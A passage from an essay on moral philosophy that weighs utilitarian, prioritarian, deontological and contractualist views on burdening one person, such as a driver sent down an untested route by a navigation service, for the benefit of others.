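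Rawls also asked what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", but he thought they would use the maximin rule, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best, rather than gamble on the average. For the commuters, this rule forbids exploring, since 45 minutes is worse than 30. Harsanyi (1975) replied that following maximin strictly leads to absurd decisions, such as refusing a very safe operation for a painful condition because the anaesthetic might kill you. But not everyone may choose expected utility either. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) notes that critics have asked how anyone could know that all rational people would accept Harsanyi's principle, or Rawls's.

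Surveys show that people do not think as Harsanyi's observer does, though they do not settle what a rational person would choose. *To Be or not To Be Involved* (2006) used questionnaires to compare how people rank risky payments with how they rank distributions of income among different people. The two rankings would match if people followed Harsanyi's approach, but they differed systematically, and the differences did not depend on the respondents' cultural background.

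Fairness raises a harder problem for the argument. Suppose either Ann or a similar person must go first. Harsanyi's observer sees no difference between always choosing Ann and tossing a coin each time, because she has an equal chance of being either person and the average is the same. Many people think the coin is fairer. *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer* (2010) separates the imaginary lottery over who the observer will be from the real risks each person faces. If she may treat these differently, she can prefer the coin. Harsanyi requires her to treat them alike, so she ignores fairness.

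The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark questioned whether the observer's numbers measure welfare. Suppose a woman has no preference between an outcome worth 25 units of welfare and a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 100. Expected utility theory then places the certain outcome halfway between the other two, although its welfare is only a quarter of the way up. The difference reflects her caution about risk, so adding up the theory's numbers would not be the same as adding up welfare.

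Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, answers that the example assumes a precise scale of welfare that exists independently of choices about risk. She thinks the word "well-being" was never that precise. Asking whether one life is twice as good as another is like asking whether one cube is twice as big as another without saying whether "big" refers to side length or volume. Harsanyi chose one reasonable meaning and argued that utilitarianism is true on that meaning. If Greaves is right, his critics have not found a gap in the argument, though someone who cares about welfare in another sense need not be persuaded by it.

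Harsanyi's other argument, the aggregation theorem of 1955, does not use the veil of ignorance. It assumes that expected utility theory governs both each person's good and the overall good, and that an option is better overall if it improves someone's prospects and worsens nobody's. The overall good must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that this conclusion still holds approximately when the condition about prospects is only nearly true. The theorem does not establish that the weights are equal, so the claim that the first driver counts for as much as anyone else needs separate support.

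### The separateness of persons

Rawls thought that utilitarians apply to a whole society the reasoning a prudent person uses for herself, as the runner does when she trains through the winter, as if all its members were one person. He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Nozick objected that a person used to benefit others gets no greater good in return for his sacrifice, and that "his is the only life he has".

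Harsanyi's observer does not merge people in this way, since she knows she will be only one of them. Nozick's complaint that the first driver gets nothing back is more serious. Chappell and Meissner (2023), in *The Separateness of Persons Objection*, reply that each of the later users also has only one life. A utilitarian who asks the first driver to bear a burden accepts that the later users are distinct from her, but holds that their interests still count. *Sacrifice and Separate Persons* (2005) quotes a similar reply from the philosopher R. M. Hare, for whom equal concern for people is the same thing as giving equal weight to their interests.

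Chappell and Meissner also cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that anyone who supports taxing the rich to help people in need already accepts that one person may have to be made worse off for another's benefit. David Brink makes the point against Rawls himself, whose principles often require the wealthy to make sacrifices without compensation.

These replies show that a lack of compensation does not by itself make a burden wrong, but not that every burden resembles a tax. A tax takes money under public rules from people who can usually spare it, whereas the first patient may lose her health. Someone can support the tax and still think a side constraint protects the patient's body. Utilitarians may add that she would have agreed to the arrangement before she knew who would go first, but she already knows she is first when the doctor offers her the drug.

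Critics also charge that utilitarians treat people as mere containers for welfare, so that losing one does not matter if another holds as much. Chappell and Meissner imagine someone who has two poisoned people to treat and enough antidote for one. Something is wrong if she feels as indifferent between them as she would between a $20 note and two tens. In *Value Receptacles*, Chappell proposes a form of utilitarianism on which each person's welfare is a distinct good. One person's gain can outweigh another's loss but does not cancel it, so the loss is still a reason for regret. This view answers the charge and gives designers a reason to acknowledge what the first patient lost, but it does not change whether they should give her the drug.

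The separateness of persons alone does not determine what should replace the sum. Rawls and Nozick both built on it and arrived at very different theories. Rawls defended redistribution towards the worst off, while Nozick thought that taxing people's earnings for that purpose wronged them. *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* traces the difference to their views about which features of a person matter morally.

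### Rules for designers who make mistakes

All this assumes that the designer calculates correctly and honestly. Rule utilitarians judge an act by whether it follows the rules that would do the most good if people generally followed them. They can oppose a design that seems to raise total well-being, because they ask what would happen if designers in general were allowed to make such choices.

Suppose a rule lets designers burden a user whenever they calculate that others will gain more. Nine times in ten they are right, and total welfare rises by 100 units. One time in ten they overlook something, such as a lasting injury, and it falls by 1,200. Over ten decisions welfare falls by 300 units, so a complete ban would do more good, even though most of the decisions it prevents would have been beneficial.

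There is good reason to expect such mistakes. A service can record the minutes its users save but not the interview one of them missed. An owner who wants data to sell can estimate p a little higher or count more future users, and few outsiders could show that the estimate was wrong. The service could also lose its users' trust. Bahar and colleagues suggest that users could see deliberately inferior recommendations as a betrayal. If users then ignore good recommendations as well, the service loses part of the benefit it was trying to increase.

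An act utilitarian, who judges each choice by its own effects, also counts lost trust if she expects users to find out. She disagrees with the rule utilitarian mainly when she is confident that users won't find out, because secrecy then removes one of the harms of exploring. A rule utilitarian has to consider every designer who would feel equally confident, including those who are wrong.

The usual objection to rule utilitarianism is that the best rule would allow an exception whenever breaking it did more good, so it would permit exactly what act utilitarianism permits. The philosopher David Lyons developed a version of this argument. Rule utilitarians can answer that a rule has to work for the people who will apply it, and a designer who misjudges experiments will misjudge exceptions too. This answer is convincing for designers in general, but less so for one who has good evidence that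 an exception would save lives.

The protection such a rule gives also depends on how often designers make mistakes. If they erred one time in twenty instead of one in ten, twenty decisions would raise the total by 700, and the case for the ban would disappear. The first patient would then lose her protection because designers in general had become more careful, though her own situation had not changed.

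### Giving priority to the worse off

Prioritarians also add up benefits and losses, but they give more weight to those of people who are worse off. One way is to add up the square roots of people's welfare. Raising someone from 0 to 25 then adds 5 to the total, while raising someone from 75 to 100 adds only about 1.3. Any concave function, one that rises more and more slowly, has a similar effect.

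In each of the following cases, an experiment is certain to harm the first person by 64 units and benefit each later person by 8. The last two columns show how many later people are needed to make the experiment worthwhile.

| Case | First person | Each later person | Utilitarian | Prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone starts equal | 100 to 36 | 100 to 108 | 9 | 11 |
| The first person starts worse off | 64 to 0 | 100 to 108 | 9 | 21 |
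| The later people start worse off | 100 to 36 | 25 to 33 | 9 | 6 |

When everyone starts at 100, the square root of the first person's level falls from 10 to 6 and that of each later person rises by about 0.39, so it takes 11 later people to make up for her loss of 4. The number needed under utilitarianism is the same whatever level people start at, because it depends only on the sizes of the losses and gains. Prioritarians give much stronger protection to a first person who is already badly off. But they would burden a well-off person to help six worse-off people, even though she loses 64 units and the six gain only 48 in total.

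The square root also limits how much a utility monster's gains count. If the monster's welfare is 10,000, a gain of 100 adds only about 0.5 to the weighted total, which is less than the loss when a person falls from 1 to 0. A gain of 1,000 would add nearly 5, however, so a large enough gain to the monster still outweighs that person's loss.

Prioritarianism does not require the square root in particular. A steeper weighting would protect the badly off more and, taken to the extreme, would approach maximin. Prioritarians usually accept a range of weightings as reasonable, so the designer has to choose one, and that choice may decide the result. In the first case in the table, for example, an experiment with ten later people passes with equal weights but fails with square roots.

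Prioritarians can use the example of the cautious woman from Sen and Weymark's objection to Harsanyi. She chooses as if welfare levels of 0, 25 and 100 were worth their square roots, 0, 5 and 10. If everyone were like her and welfare had the independent scale that Greaves doubts, Harsanyi's observer would maximise the sum of the square roots of people's welfare, which is in effect prioritarian.

Utilitarianism and prioritarianism are harder to reconcile when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose everyone has a welfare of 36, and a policy would give each person an even chance of 0 or 100. Everyone's expected welfare rises to 50, so utilitarians approve. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each person's final welfare expects the average to fall from 6 to 5, so she rejects the policy even though it improves every person's prospects. If she takes the square root of each person's expected welfare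 instead, she approves, but she then gives no extra weight to the people who end up at 0.

The first person's complaint that she gets nothing in return also applies to a weighted sum. If she starts at 64 and falls to 0, her loss counts twice as much as it would if she had started at 100, but the gains of 21 better-off people are still enough to justify it.

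## Rights against being used

On a utilitarian or prioritarian view, a doctor may give the first patient a drug that will probably injure her, as long as enough later patients stand to gain. Nozick rejected this reasoning because he regarded her rights as side constraints, which limit what other people may do to her in pursuing their goals, however good those goals are.

A designer could also treat rights as a goal and try to minimise violations. A set of lecture slides, *Nozick on Rights* (2019), quotes the passage in which Nozick distinguishes this goal from a side constraint. The goal allows violating one person's rights when that lowers the total number of violations, but a side constraint does not. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2022) gives his example of a mob whose rampage would violate many people's rights. Someone who minimises violations would violate one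 innocent person's rights if that would prevent the rampage, while someone who accepts side constraints would refuse.

Suppose two clinics are each about to give a patient a dangerous drug without telling her. A third clinic knows they would stop if they saw a bad result, which it could produce by secretly giving the drug to one of its own patients. There would then be one violation instead of two. A side constraint still forbids this, because it limits what each clinic may do and doesn't require clinics to minimize the total number of violations.

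### One violation to prevent two

Deontology is the view that some acts are wrong even if they would lead to the best outcome. Hurley (2013), in *Paradox of Deontology*, describes a puzzle for this view. If violating a patient's rights is so bad, it seems odd to forbid a violation that would prevent two others like it.

In the Fraser Institute's account, Nozick replies that the puzzle rests on a misunderstanding of what side constraints are for. Nobody should use a person as a tool for others' purposes, and protecting other people's rights is one such purpose. The third clinic's patient can complain that the clinic used her, while the other two patients' complaints are against their own clinics.

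This explains who may complain to whom, but not why one patient's complaint should matter more than what two others will suffer. *Prerogatives, Restrictions, and Rights* (2005) finds that Nozick never gave a sustained justification for side constraints, and it develops one from his remarks. It starts from the claim that a person need not sacrifice herself for the best overall outcome. The third clinic's patient, for example, may decline to volunteer for the drug even though volunteering would spare two people. If the clinic could then give it to her anyway, her freedom to decline would be worth very little, so the clinic must not override it. A utilitarian will deny that she was free to decline. And some people support conscription even though they accept that nobody has to volunteer for the army.

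The lecture slides add a harder case, in which the same agent would commit the later violations. Suppose the third clinic expects to deceive two of its patients next year unless it deceives one today. All three patients would have a complaint against the same clinic, so asking whom each complaint is against no longer helps. A defender of constraints has to say that what the clinic owes today's patient does not depend on how badly it will behave next year. That seems right if the clinic can choose to behave better, but less obvious if it can't.

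### What makes a use wrongful

Kant wrote that we must treat humanity "never merely as a means". The word "merely" matters because people use one another all the time. A passenger uses a bus driver to cross town, and the driver uses the passenger to earn a living. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means*, Samuel Kerstein counts someone as using another person if he deliberately does something to or with her to achieve an end, and intends her presence or participation to help. An usher who pushes a spectator aside to catch a falling child does not use the spectator, who was only in the way. Benefiting from what someone did is not enough either, so the 999 later commuters do not use the first driver, although the navigation service does.

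On one account, using a person is wrong when she could not have consented to it. In Onora O'Neill's version, a person can consent only if she could stop the use by refusing. A repairer who lies about a customer's refrigerator takes that power away, since the customer does not know what she is agreeing to. But a collapsed jogger can't refuse either, and a passer-by who revives him does nothing wrong. Blaming only those who caused the inability to refuse would avoid this problem, but it would also excuse a man who assaults a woman someone else has drugged.

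Another explanation of why it is wrong to use a person is that she could not share the end for which she was used. If a surgeon wants to kill a healthy patient for his organs, the patient cannot rationally adopt that aim, because he plans to attend his daughter's wedding and would not give that up. This explanation has trouble with sport. A tennis player who tries to win a tournament uses her opponent, who cannot share the aim of her winning because he is trying to win it himself, yet she does not wrong him.

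In *Treating Others Merely as Means* (2009), Kerstein combines the two ideas in a condition meant to avoid such results. Roughly, an agent treats someone merely as a means if she can't reasonably believe either that he can consent to the use or that he can share its end. The passer-by doesn't meet this condition, because the jogger can share the end of staying alive, and neither does the tennis player, because her opponent could have withdrawn. Nor does a passenger who hails a cab without knowing that someone has hypnotised the driver into accepting every fare, since the condition depends on what she can reasonably believe. Kerstein adds a clause for cases where the person being used is himself wrongfully using somebody, such as a mugger whose victim shoves him into his accomplice to escape.

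Critics object that the ability to consent is too weak a protection. *Consent and the Mere Means Principle* argues that a servile person may agree to being used merely as a means, so the principle cannot be about consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rich man who offers to pay for a poor woman's children to attend excellent schools if she becomes his personal slave. She understands the offer and could turn it down. Kerstein's test gives only a sufficient condition for wrongful use, and the offer does not meet it, so the test leaves open whether the rich man acts wrongly. The test also implies that it is wrong to use one unwilling person to save a million from a nuclear attack, which many people would permit.

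Melissa Fahmy has proposed a third approach, on which using someone is wrongful if it breaches a duty owed to them. This explains why young hikers who get lost and secretly follow an experienced stranger down a mountain don't wrongfully use him. He had no chance to consent, but they had no duty to ask. The approach is less helpful in the first driver's case. People who disagree about whether the service owes her the fastest known road will also disagree about whether it wrongfully used her, and the approach gives them no way to resolve the disagreement.

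### Harm as a means and as a side effect

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, the doctrine holds that an agent may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to the same good. The standard example compares two bomber pilots. One destroys a military target, knowing that some civilians nearby will die. The other kills the same number of civilians to frighten their government into surrendering. Under the doctrine, the first bombing may be permissible and the second is wrong. The doctrine usually also requires that the good be proportionate to the harm, and plausible versions require the agent to look for less harmful ways to achieve that good.

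The philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that, strictly speaking, the terror bomber only needs the civilians to seem dead until the war ends. He could therefore claim that he never intended their deaths, and almost anyone who harms people for a purpose could make a similar claim.

Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, revised the doctrine to close this loophole. His version applies whenever an agent deliberately involves someone to further a purpose through her involvement, and she is harmed as a result. Quinn called this direct agency, and thought it needs a stronger justification than causing an equal harm indirectly, because the agent also wrongs the victim by presuming that she is available for his purposes.

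*Actions, Intentions, and Consequences* (2010), a summary of Quinn's article of the same name, retells an example that resembles an experiment. Doctors have too few resources to deal with a new and deadly disease. In one version, they treat the patients who are easiest to cure and leave the stubborn cases untreated. In the other, they leave the stubborn cases untreated in order to watch how the disease develops. The same patients go without treatment in both versions, none of them knows this, and the long-term medical benefit is equal. Most people still find the second version worse.

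Quinn also distinguished between exploiting a person and eliminating one, which philosophers now often call opportunistic and eliminative harm. One useful test is how the agent's plan would have gone without the victim. The terror bomber would have had nobody to frighten the government with, so he benefits from the civilians' presence. The usher would have reached the child sooner. Both act on somebody deliberately, but only the terror bomber uses his victims as a resource, which makes opportunistic harm harder to justify.

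Some philosophers doubt that intentions can make an act wrong. Suppose the familiar road is closed, so the new road is the only way to work. A service would send the driver down it whether its only aim was to get her there or to collect the data. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, raises this kind of objection against Quinn, whose explanation would count permissible acts as wrong when people do them for the reasons he finds offensive. T. M. Scanlon holds that a bad intention shows a fault in how the agent reasoned but does not make an otherwise permissible act impermissible.

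### Testing the four kinds of hardship

If intentions do matter, the four kinds of hardship come out differently.

| Person burdened | Does the system need her to take part? | Does it need her to lose anything? | Can she refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driver on the untested road, who doesn't know it is a test | Yes | No | No |
| A needy claimant in a queue | Yes | Yes | Yes, by giving up the benefit |
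| A creditworthy applicant facing a higher threshold | Yes | No | Yes, by giving up the loan |
| A viewer kept awake by autoplay | Yes | No, but she loses sleep by doing what the service wants | Yes, if she notices |

The service learns what it wanted even if the untested road turns out to be fast and the driver gains ten minutes. Any time she loses on a slow road therefore does nothing for the plan, so the traditional doctrine counts it as a side effect. On Quinn's version, sending her is direct agency, and it is opportunistic because the service would learn nothing without someone to send. Kerstein's test also counts against the service if it keeps the experiment secret. She can't refuse an experiment she doesn't know about, and if she is on her way to a job interview, she can't share the aim of timing a road that will probably make her late. If the service told her the road was untested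 and let her choose, that objection would no longer apply.

A control group in a medical trial is closer to Quinn's disease example. The Harvard doctors needed some babies to go without ECMO for comparison. They needed to know what happened to those babies, but they did not need any of them to die.

An ordeal works through the burden it imposes, so the claimant's lost afternoon is part of the office's means. By Bennett's reasoning, the office strictly needs people only to believe that the queue is long, and the clinic that Eyal and Herlitz modelled on Willy Wonka relies on this belief. But creating that belief without a long queue requires deception, so an honest office has to make people wait.

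Not all harm caused as a means is wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a dentist probes a patient's mouth and asks where it hurts. The dentist needs the pain to find the bad tooth, and the patient benefits. A claimant who reaches the front of the queue is a little like this patient, unlike one who gives up after an hour. The office acts eliminatively towards the less needy people it deters, because its aim would be served just as well if they had never existed. They lose only a benefit that the office meant for somebody else.

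The tests therefore give different answers about which is worse. A secret experiment on the road fails the consent test even though the driver's loss is only a side effect, while a queue that everybody can see passes it even though the queue works by being unpleasant. The queue passes less convincingly if the claimant is already entitled to the benefit or can't live without it, because she can then refuse to wait only in the sense that the poor mother can refuse to become a slave.

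The lender with a higher threshold wants evidence, and would be just as pleased if every creditworthy applicant already had it, so their trouble in getting it is a side effect. The lender does intend the threshold to be too hard for applicants who would not repay, but they have no claim to a loan. The duty to minimise foreseen harm still counts against this lender. If it chose a threshold of 0.7 when 0.61 would have been just as accurate, it could not use double effect as a defence. The philosopher Michael Walzer goes further and argues that agents must accept some extra risk, or give up some benefit, to reduce the harm they foresee. On his view, the lender might have to accept a few bad loans.

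The video service profits from the viewer's presence and doesn't need her to be tired, but it tries to keep her watching for ten more minutes when she could be asleep. McMahan (1994), in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*, proposes a version of the doctrine that covers this case. Intending an effect is as bad as intending a harm if the agent believes that the effect is itself a harm under another description, or that it is enough to cause significant harm or a high probability of it. While the staff know nothing about the lost sleep, they intend only viewing. Once they have read the figures and kept the feature, they can no longer call her tiredness a mere side effect, provided that it is significant. The same reasoning applies to the clinic managers who learn that short consultations bring patients back three times.

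Some ways of raising engagement depend on the user suffering. If a platform sends absent students reminders of what their friends are doing without them, it relies on the students feeling left out. A reminder that made nobody feel worse about being away would bring fewer students back.

### When the system exists to serve the person it uses

The commuter relied on the service to get her to work, and that seems to make its conduct worse than a stranger's would be. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, lawyer or doctor, is trusted to use power or judgement on another person's behalf and must therefore put that person's interests ahead of their own.

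The idea supplies the duty missing from Fahmy's account, without which there can be no breach. McMahan doubts that the patients in Quinn's disease example have a right to treatment, because we know only that they are ill, and need alone may not create a right. A promise or the acceptance of payment can create one. A doctor who has taken these people on as her patients has done something close to promising. If she leaves them untreated to study them, she breaches a duty that a stranger would not have.

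The commuter follows the service's directions because she thinks they are advice about her own trip. If the council had sent residents a leaflet asking them to try the new road, she might have lost the same ten minutes, but nobody would have betrayed her trust.

Loyalty is harder to define when a fiduciary serves many people. On one reading, the service owes loyalty to each driver separately. Bahar and colleagues' "fiduciary" bandits fit this reading, because they guarantee that no recommendation leaves a user with worse prospects than acting alone. On the other reading, the service owes loyalty to its users together and must only be impartial among them, which would permit it to send somebody first. A trustee managing one fund for three children may have to choose investments that suit one child better than another. But if each child has a separate account, the trustee may not spend one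 child's money to learn how to invest for the others. A driver's time seems more like a separate account than a share in a common fund, which favors the first reading.

A benefits office with a fixed budget cannot put every claimant's interests first, because money given to one claimant is unavailable to the others. Its duty of loyalty probably allows queues, but it does require the office to impose them for the claimants' sake and not to save itself from searching its own files.

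A fiduciary's strictest duty is usually not to profit from his position without the other person's agreement. A navigation company that sends the first driver out to collect data for sale plainly breaks this duty. So does a service that keeps a viewer awake to sell more advertising, if it is a fiduciary. Its managers could reply that they sell entertainment and never promised loyalty, just as a café does not promise to stop serving a customer who has drunk too much coffee. That reply is weaker for a chatbot that invites people to ask for personal advice.

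A system's loyalty to its users doesn't permit it to shift harm from them onto other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether a self-driving car should protect its passengers or the pedestrians around it, and whether drivers accept a risk by driving that pedestrians have not accepted. Pedestrians have a right not to be run over even though they have no claim to the car's loyalty.

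### Burdens too small to violate a right

If people had a right against every loss that others deliberately involve them in, courts could not call jurors. McMahan objects to Quinn that a jury summons deliberately involves a person and restricts her liberty, yet nobody thinks it specially wrong. Quinn answered that direct agency matters only when the act would violate a right in any case.

McMahan thinks this view permits too much. He imagines a man who asks his rich uncle to go out in a storm and close the car windows, hoping that lightning will kill the uncle. The chance is one in a million and the request violates no right, but the man's hope still makes asking vile. McMahan would keep a general presumption against such conduct and list the facts that cancel it, such as consent and guilt. In the juror's case, her duty to serve cancels the presumption.

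Commuters might also have a duty to take a turn at exploring, since everyone who uses the map benefits from other people's trips. This argument has some force where the burden is small and really does rotate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes that taxpayers seem to have no right against bearing the cost of their taxes, although they have done nothing to forfeit their income. But jury duty and taxes rest on public laws. No such law requires the first driver to explore, and a company cannot create a civic duty by changing its software.

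Even if a ten-minute delay violates no right, the service may violate one by lying. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, describe a student, Jack, who wants to ask Mary out without Sam watching. Jack tells Sam a made-up story about music at a coffeehouse, and Sam drives off to hear it and dies in a collision with a drunk driver. Jack violates Sam's right not to be deceived, but only mildly, and Sam's death does not make the lie anything like murder. Likewise, if the app lies to the first driver by telling her that the new road is her best route, it wrongs her mildly whether she loses fifteen minutes or gains ten.

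Nozick's theory may prohibit too much. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) argues that he slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The separateness of persons may show that it is wrong to do certain things to a person for others' benefit, but it doesn't follow that it is wrong to impose any burden on her at all.

### How many others are enough

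Kant thought the ban on treating people merely as means had no exceptions. In *Deontology*, Rawling contrasts absolute constraints with threshold constraints, which forbid an act only until the consequences of refusing become bad enough. Someone who accepts a threshold can refuse to kill one person to save five but agree to kill one to save a million.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, justifying an act as the lesser evil differs from adding up welfare because the person harmed keeps her right. The good must therefore be substantially greater than the harm, and many people think she is owed compensation afterwards. More controversially, some philosophers believe she may resist.

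In the earlier drug example, a utilitarian would go ahead if there were 1,200 later patients. If the gain had to be ten times the loss, the doctor would need 11,990. The choice of ten is arbitrary, and it is hard to believe that adding one patient to a queue of nearly 12,000 could make it right to injure somebody. Requiring a multiple also only raises the number of patients needed, so enough slight gains would still justify the injury. A defender could instead count only gains as serious as the first patient's injury, in which case gains of one unit each would never be enough.

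Saul Smilansky denies that a theory with thresholds is really deontological. Cook defends the name in a thesis, stressing that constraints still come first. At least for the first patient, such a theory differs in practice from utilitarianism, because she has a veto below the threshold and can still ask for compensation above it.

### Constraints when nobody knows the outcome

Risk poses a further problem for absolute constraints. Suppose that nobody may ever kill an innocent person for the benefit of others. Every ambulance has some chance of killing a pedestrian, so if the constraint forbids any chance of a death, it forbids ambulances.

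The right could instead forbid only risks of harm above a limit, such as one in a thousand. A navigation service could then send 10,000 drivers down 10,000 untested roads, each with a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal crash. Each decision is well within the limit, but the chance that at least one driver dies is about 63 per cent. The right would forbid this if it applied to the 10,000 decisions as a single plan. But then any service that grows large enough would violate the right, however small the risk on each trip.

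Looking at the agent's intention removes some of these difficulties. The ambulance crew do not need the pedestrian for anything, so the risk to him is a side effect. A surgeon does impose a risk of death on her patient as a means, which counts as direct agency under Quinn's definition, but she does it to lower the risk the patient already faces. The doctor with the untested drug raises his patient's risk for the sake of other people. A constraint against using someone in this way would forbid what he does but allow ambulances and surgery. Taken strictly, it would also stop the navigation service whenever the new road was even slightly more dangerous than the old one.

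Jonathan Quong's view of careful driving suggests a way to permit such small risks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that letting people drive carefully does enough good overall to be justified, so nobody has a right that others stay off the roads. If occasional exploring is similar, a commuter has no right against her share of it, though a patient would still have a right against an 80 per cent chance of lasting injury. The drawback is that people's rights then depend partly on the overall good, when rights were supposed to limit its pursuit. Contractualists try to avoid this by asking whether the practice is acceptable to each person who runs the risk.

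## Justifying the burden to each person who may bear it

Contractualists who follow Scanlon judge an act by principles that no one could reasonably reject. Suikkanen (2019), in *Ex ante and ex post contractualism*, explains how they choose between principles. Each person may object to a principle only because of what it does to her, not because of its total effect on everyone. She can't reasonably reject a principle for burdening her if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Contractualists therefore choose the principle whose strongest individual objection is weaker than the strongest objection to any alternative.

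Scanlon also counts objections that don't concern welfare, such as objections about losing control of one's own body or being unable to rely on other people's assurances. All objections must still rest on reasons that anyone in the same position would have. A commuter may object to a route because it makes her late, but not because it passes her old school.

### The Transmitter Room

Scanlon's best-known case, which Bertram (2006) quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, concerns a man named Jones. Electrical equipment has fallen on his arm in the transmitter room of a television station, mashing his hand and giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match has an hour left, and his injury won't get worse if they wait.

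Suppose the wait would lower Jones's welfare by 10,000 units and the interruption would lower each viewer's by one. A utilitarian would leave him there if more than 10,000 people were watching. A prioritarian would require more viewers, but would also leave him there if there were enough. Scanlon would free him at once, however many were watching, because no single viewer can claim that fifteen minutes of football matters as much to her as the shocks matter to Jones. Nobody experiences the viewers' combined disappointment.

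Bertram doubts that most people are convinced we should help Jones right away. If he is right, the case is weaker evidence for Scanlon's theory, though a viewer who would let Jones wait still has to explain to him why.

The same reasoning protects the first patient in the drug example. She risks losing 300 units from an injury, while each later patient stands to gain one. Adding more later patients makes no difference, because it doesn't strengthen any individual's objection.

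### When numbers may count

Comparing objections one at a time gives no answer when the strongest objections on each side are equal. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) gives an example in which speeding ambulances will kill one person, but two will die if ambulances obey the ordinary traffic rules. Scanlon lets the second of the two break the tie, since otherwise her life would have no effect on the decision. Some contractualists reject this argument.

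Comparing objections one person at a time is harder to accept when the harms are only slightly unequal. If a hospital can save one person from death or a hundred from paralysis, the dying person has the strongest objection, so the hospital must let the hundred become paralysed. Supporters of limited aggregation try to avoid this result by adding up only claims that are close enough in strength to the strongest competing claim. A hundred cases of paralysis can then outweigh one death, but no number of interrupted football matches can outweigh one person's severe pain.

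The main difficulty comes with a third group. Suppose the hospital can save one person from death, a thousand from losing a leg or a million from breaking a finger. Suppose also that a lost leg is close enough in severity to death to be weighed against it, and a broken finger is close enough to a lost leg, but not to death. The thousand legs then outweigh the one life, and the million fingers outweigh the thousand legs, yet the one life takes priority over the fingers. Whichever option the hospital chooses, another takes priority over it.

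Van Gils argues in a thesis that views of this kind work only when there are at most two groups of claimants. Van Gils proposes an alternative that handles any number of groups but cannot justify Scanlon's verdict about Jones, and urges contractualists to accept that loss. The loss is serious for a theory that gets much of its appeal from such cases. But a designer can't ignore the two-group limit, because a benefits office or a hospital nearly always burdens people in more than two ways.

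### Before the outcome or after it

When losses are uncertain, contractualists disagree about whether to judge a principle ex ante, by each person's prospects before the outcome is known, or ex post, by how each person ends up. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, describes a hypothetical virus that will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. Several vaccines are possible, but we can produce only one. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, scores full health as 10, death as 0 and life with one paralysed leg as 8. The table shows the largest loss any child would suffer compared with full health.

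| Vaccine | What happens | Largest expected loss, ex ante | Largest loss, ex post |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child lives, with one leg paralysed | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | Each child separately has a 99.9 per cent chance of full health and a 0.1 per cent chance of death | 0.01 | 10 |
| 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy, and 1,000 whom doctors can already name die | 10 | 10 |

Ex ante contractualists prefer vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. Ex post contractualists choose vaccine 1 because they expect vaccine 2 to kill about a thousand children and are practically certain it will kill at least one. A child who dies will have a stronger objection than a child with a paralysed leg.

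Frick defends vaccine 2 by considering a single child. If Clara were the only patient, someone who cared only about her would choose vaccine 2, because it gives her an expected score of 9.99 instead of 8. She would have no complaint if she were unlucky. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happens, we can tell each of them that we did what was best for her on the evidence we had. It would be odd if Clara had a complaint just because a million other children took the same gamble.

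Ex post contractualists answer with a case by Sophia Reibetanz Moreau, which Suikkanen retells. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine, and one of them is certain to hit it. Only you can remove it, but you would catch pneumonia. The explosion would be ten times as bad for the victim as pneumonia would be for you. Each labourer's expected loss is therefore only a tenth of yours, so the ex ante view permits you to leave the mine there. Reibetanz Moreau objects that you know somebody will suffer the full injury, and that not knowing who it will be is no reason to count it as a hundredth of an injury.

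The ex ante view also favours people already known to be in danger. In another of Frick's cases, a mining company can rescue one trapped miner or spend the money on making the mine safer for 100 others, whose risk of death would fall from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. The safety work would save two lives on average, but on the ex ante view the trapped miner has the strongest claim, so the company must rescue him. With 1,000 other miners, the safety work would save 20 lives on average, and the ex ante view would still favour the rescue. Frick concedes that this goes too far and that contractualists must also appeal to other principles, such as concern for overall loss of life. Rüger replies that ex post contractualists could appeal to the same principles in the case of the vaccines.

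John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, examines the tension between saving the greater number and saving those most at risk. He finds that the ex ante view fits our intuitions in many such cases but may not be a complete ethics of risk.

### Unlucky victims and doomed ones

Vaccines 2 and 3 both lead to about a thousand deaths, but with vaccine 2 we know that someone will die, whereas with vaccine 3 there are particular children who we know will die. Frick thinks this difference matters. Rüger tests this claim with a version of vaccine 3 in which doctors have found exactly 1,000 children with a gene that makes the vaccine useless, but a computer failure has destroyed the list. Those children are still certain to die, but as far as anyone can tell, each child's risk is again 0.1 per cent, so the ex ante view permits the vaccine.

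In a second example, a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, leaving each of those hostages slightly disfigured and with a welfare of 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will protect her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected welfare of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. The ex ante view therefore lets one hostage die to spare 25 others a slight disfigurement. If only 19 hostages were in heavy glass, it would protect the person in the ordinary box. The view thus allows enough small losses to outweigh a death, which is the kind of adding up that contractualists set out to prevent.

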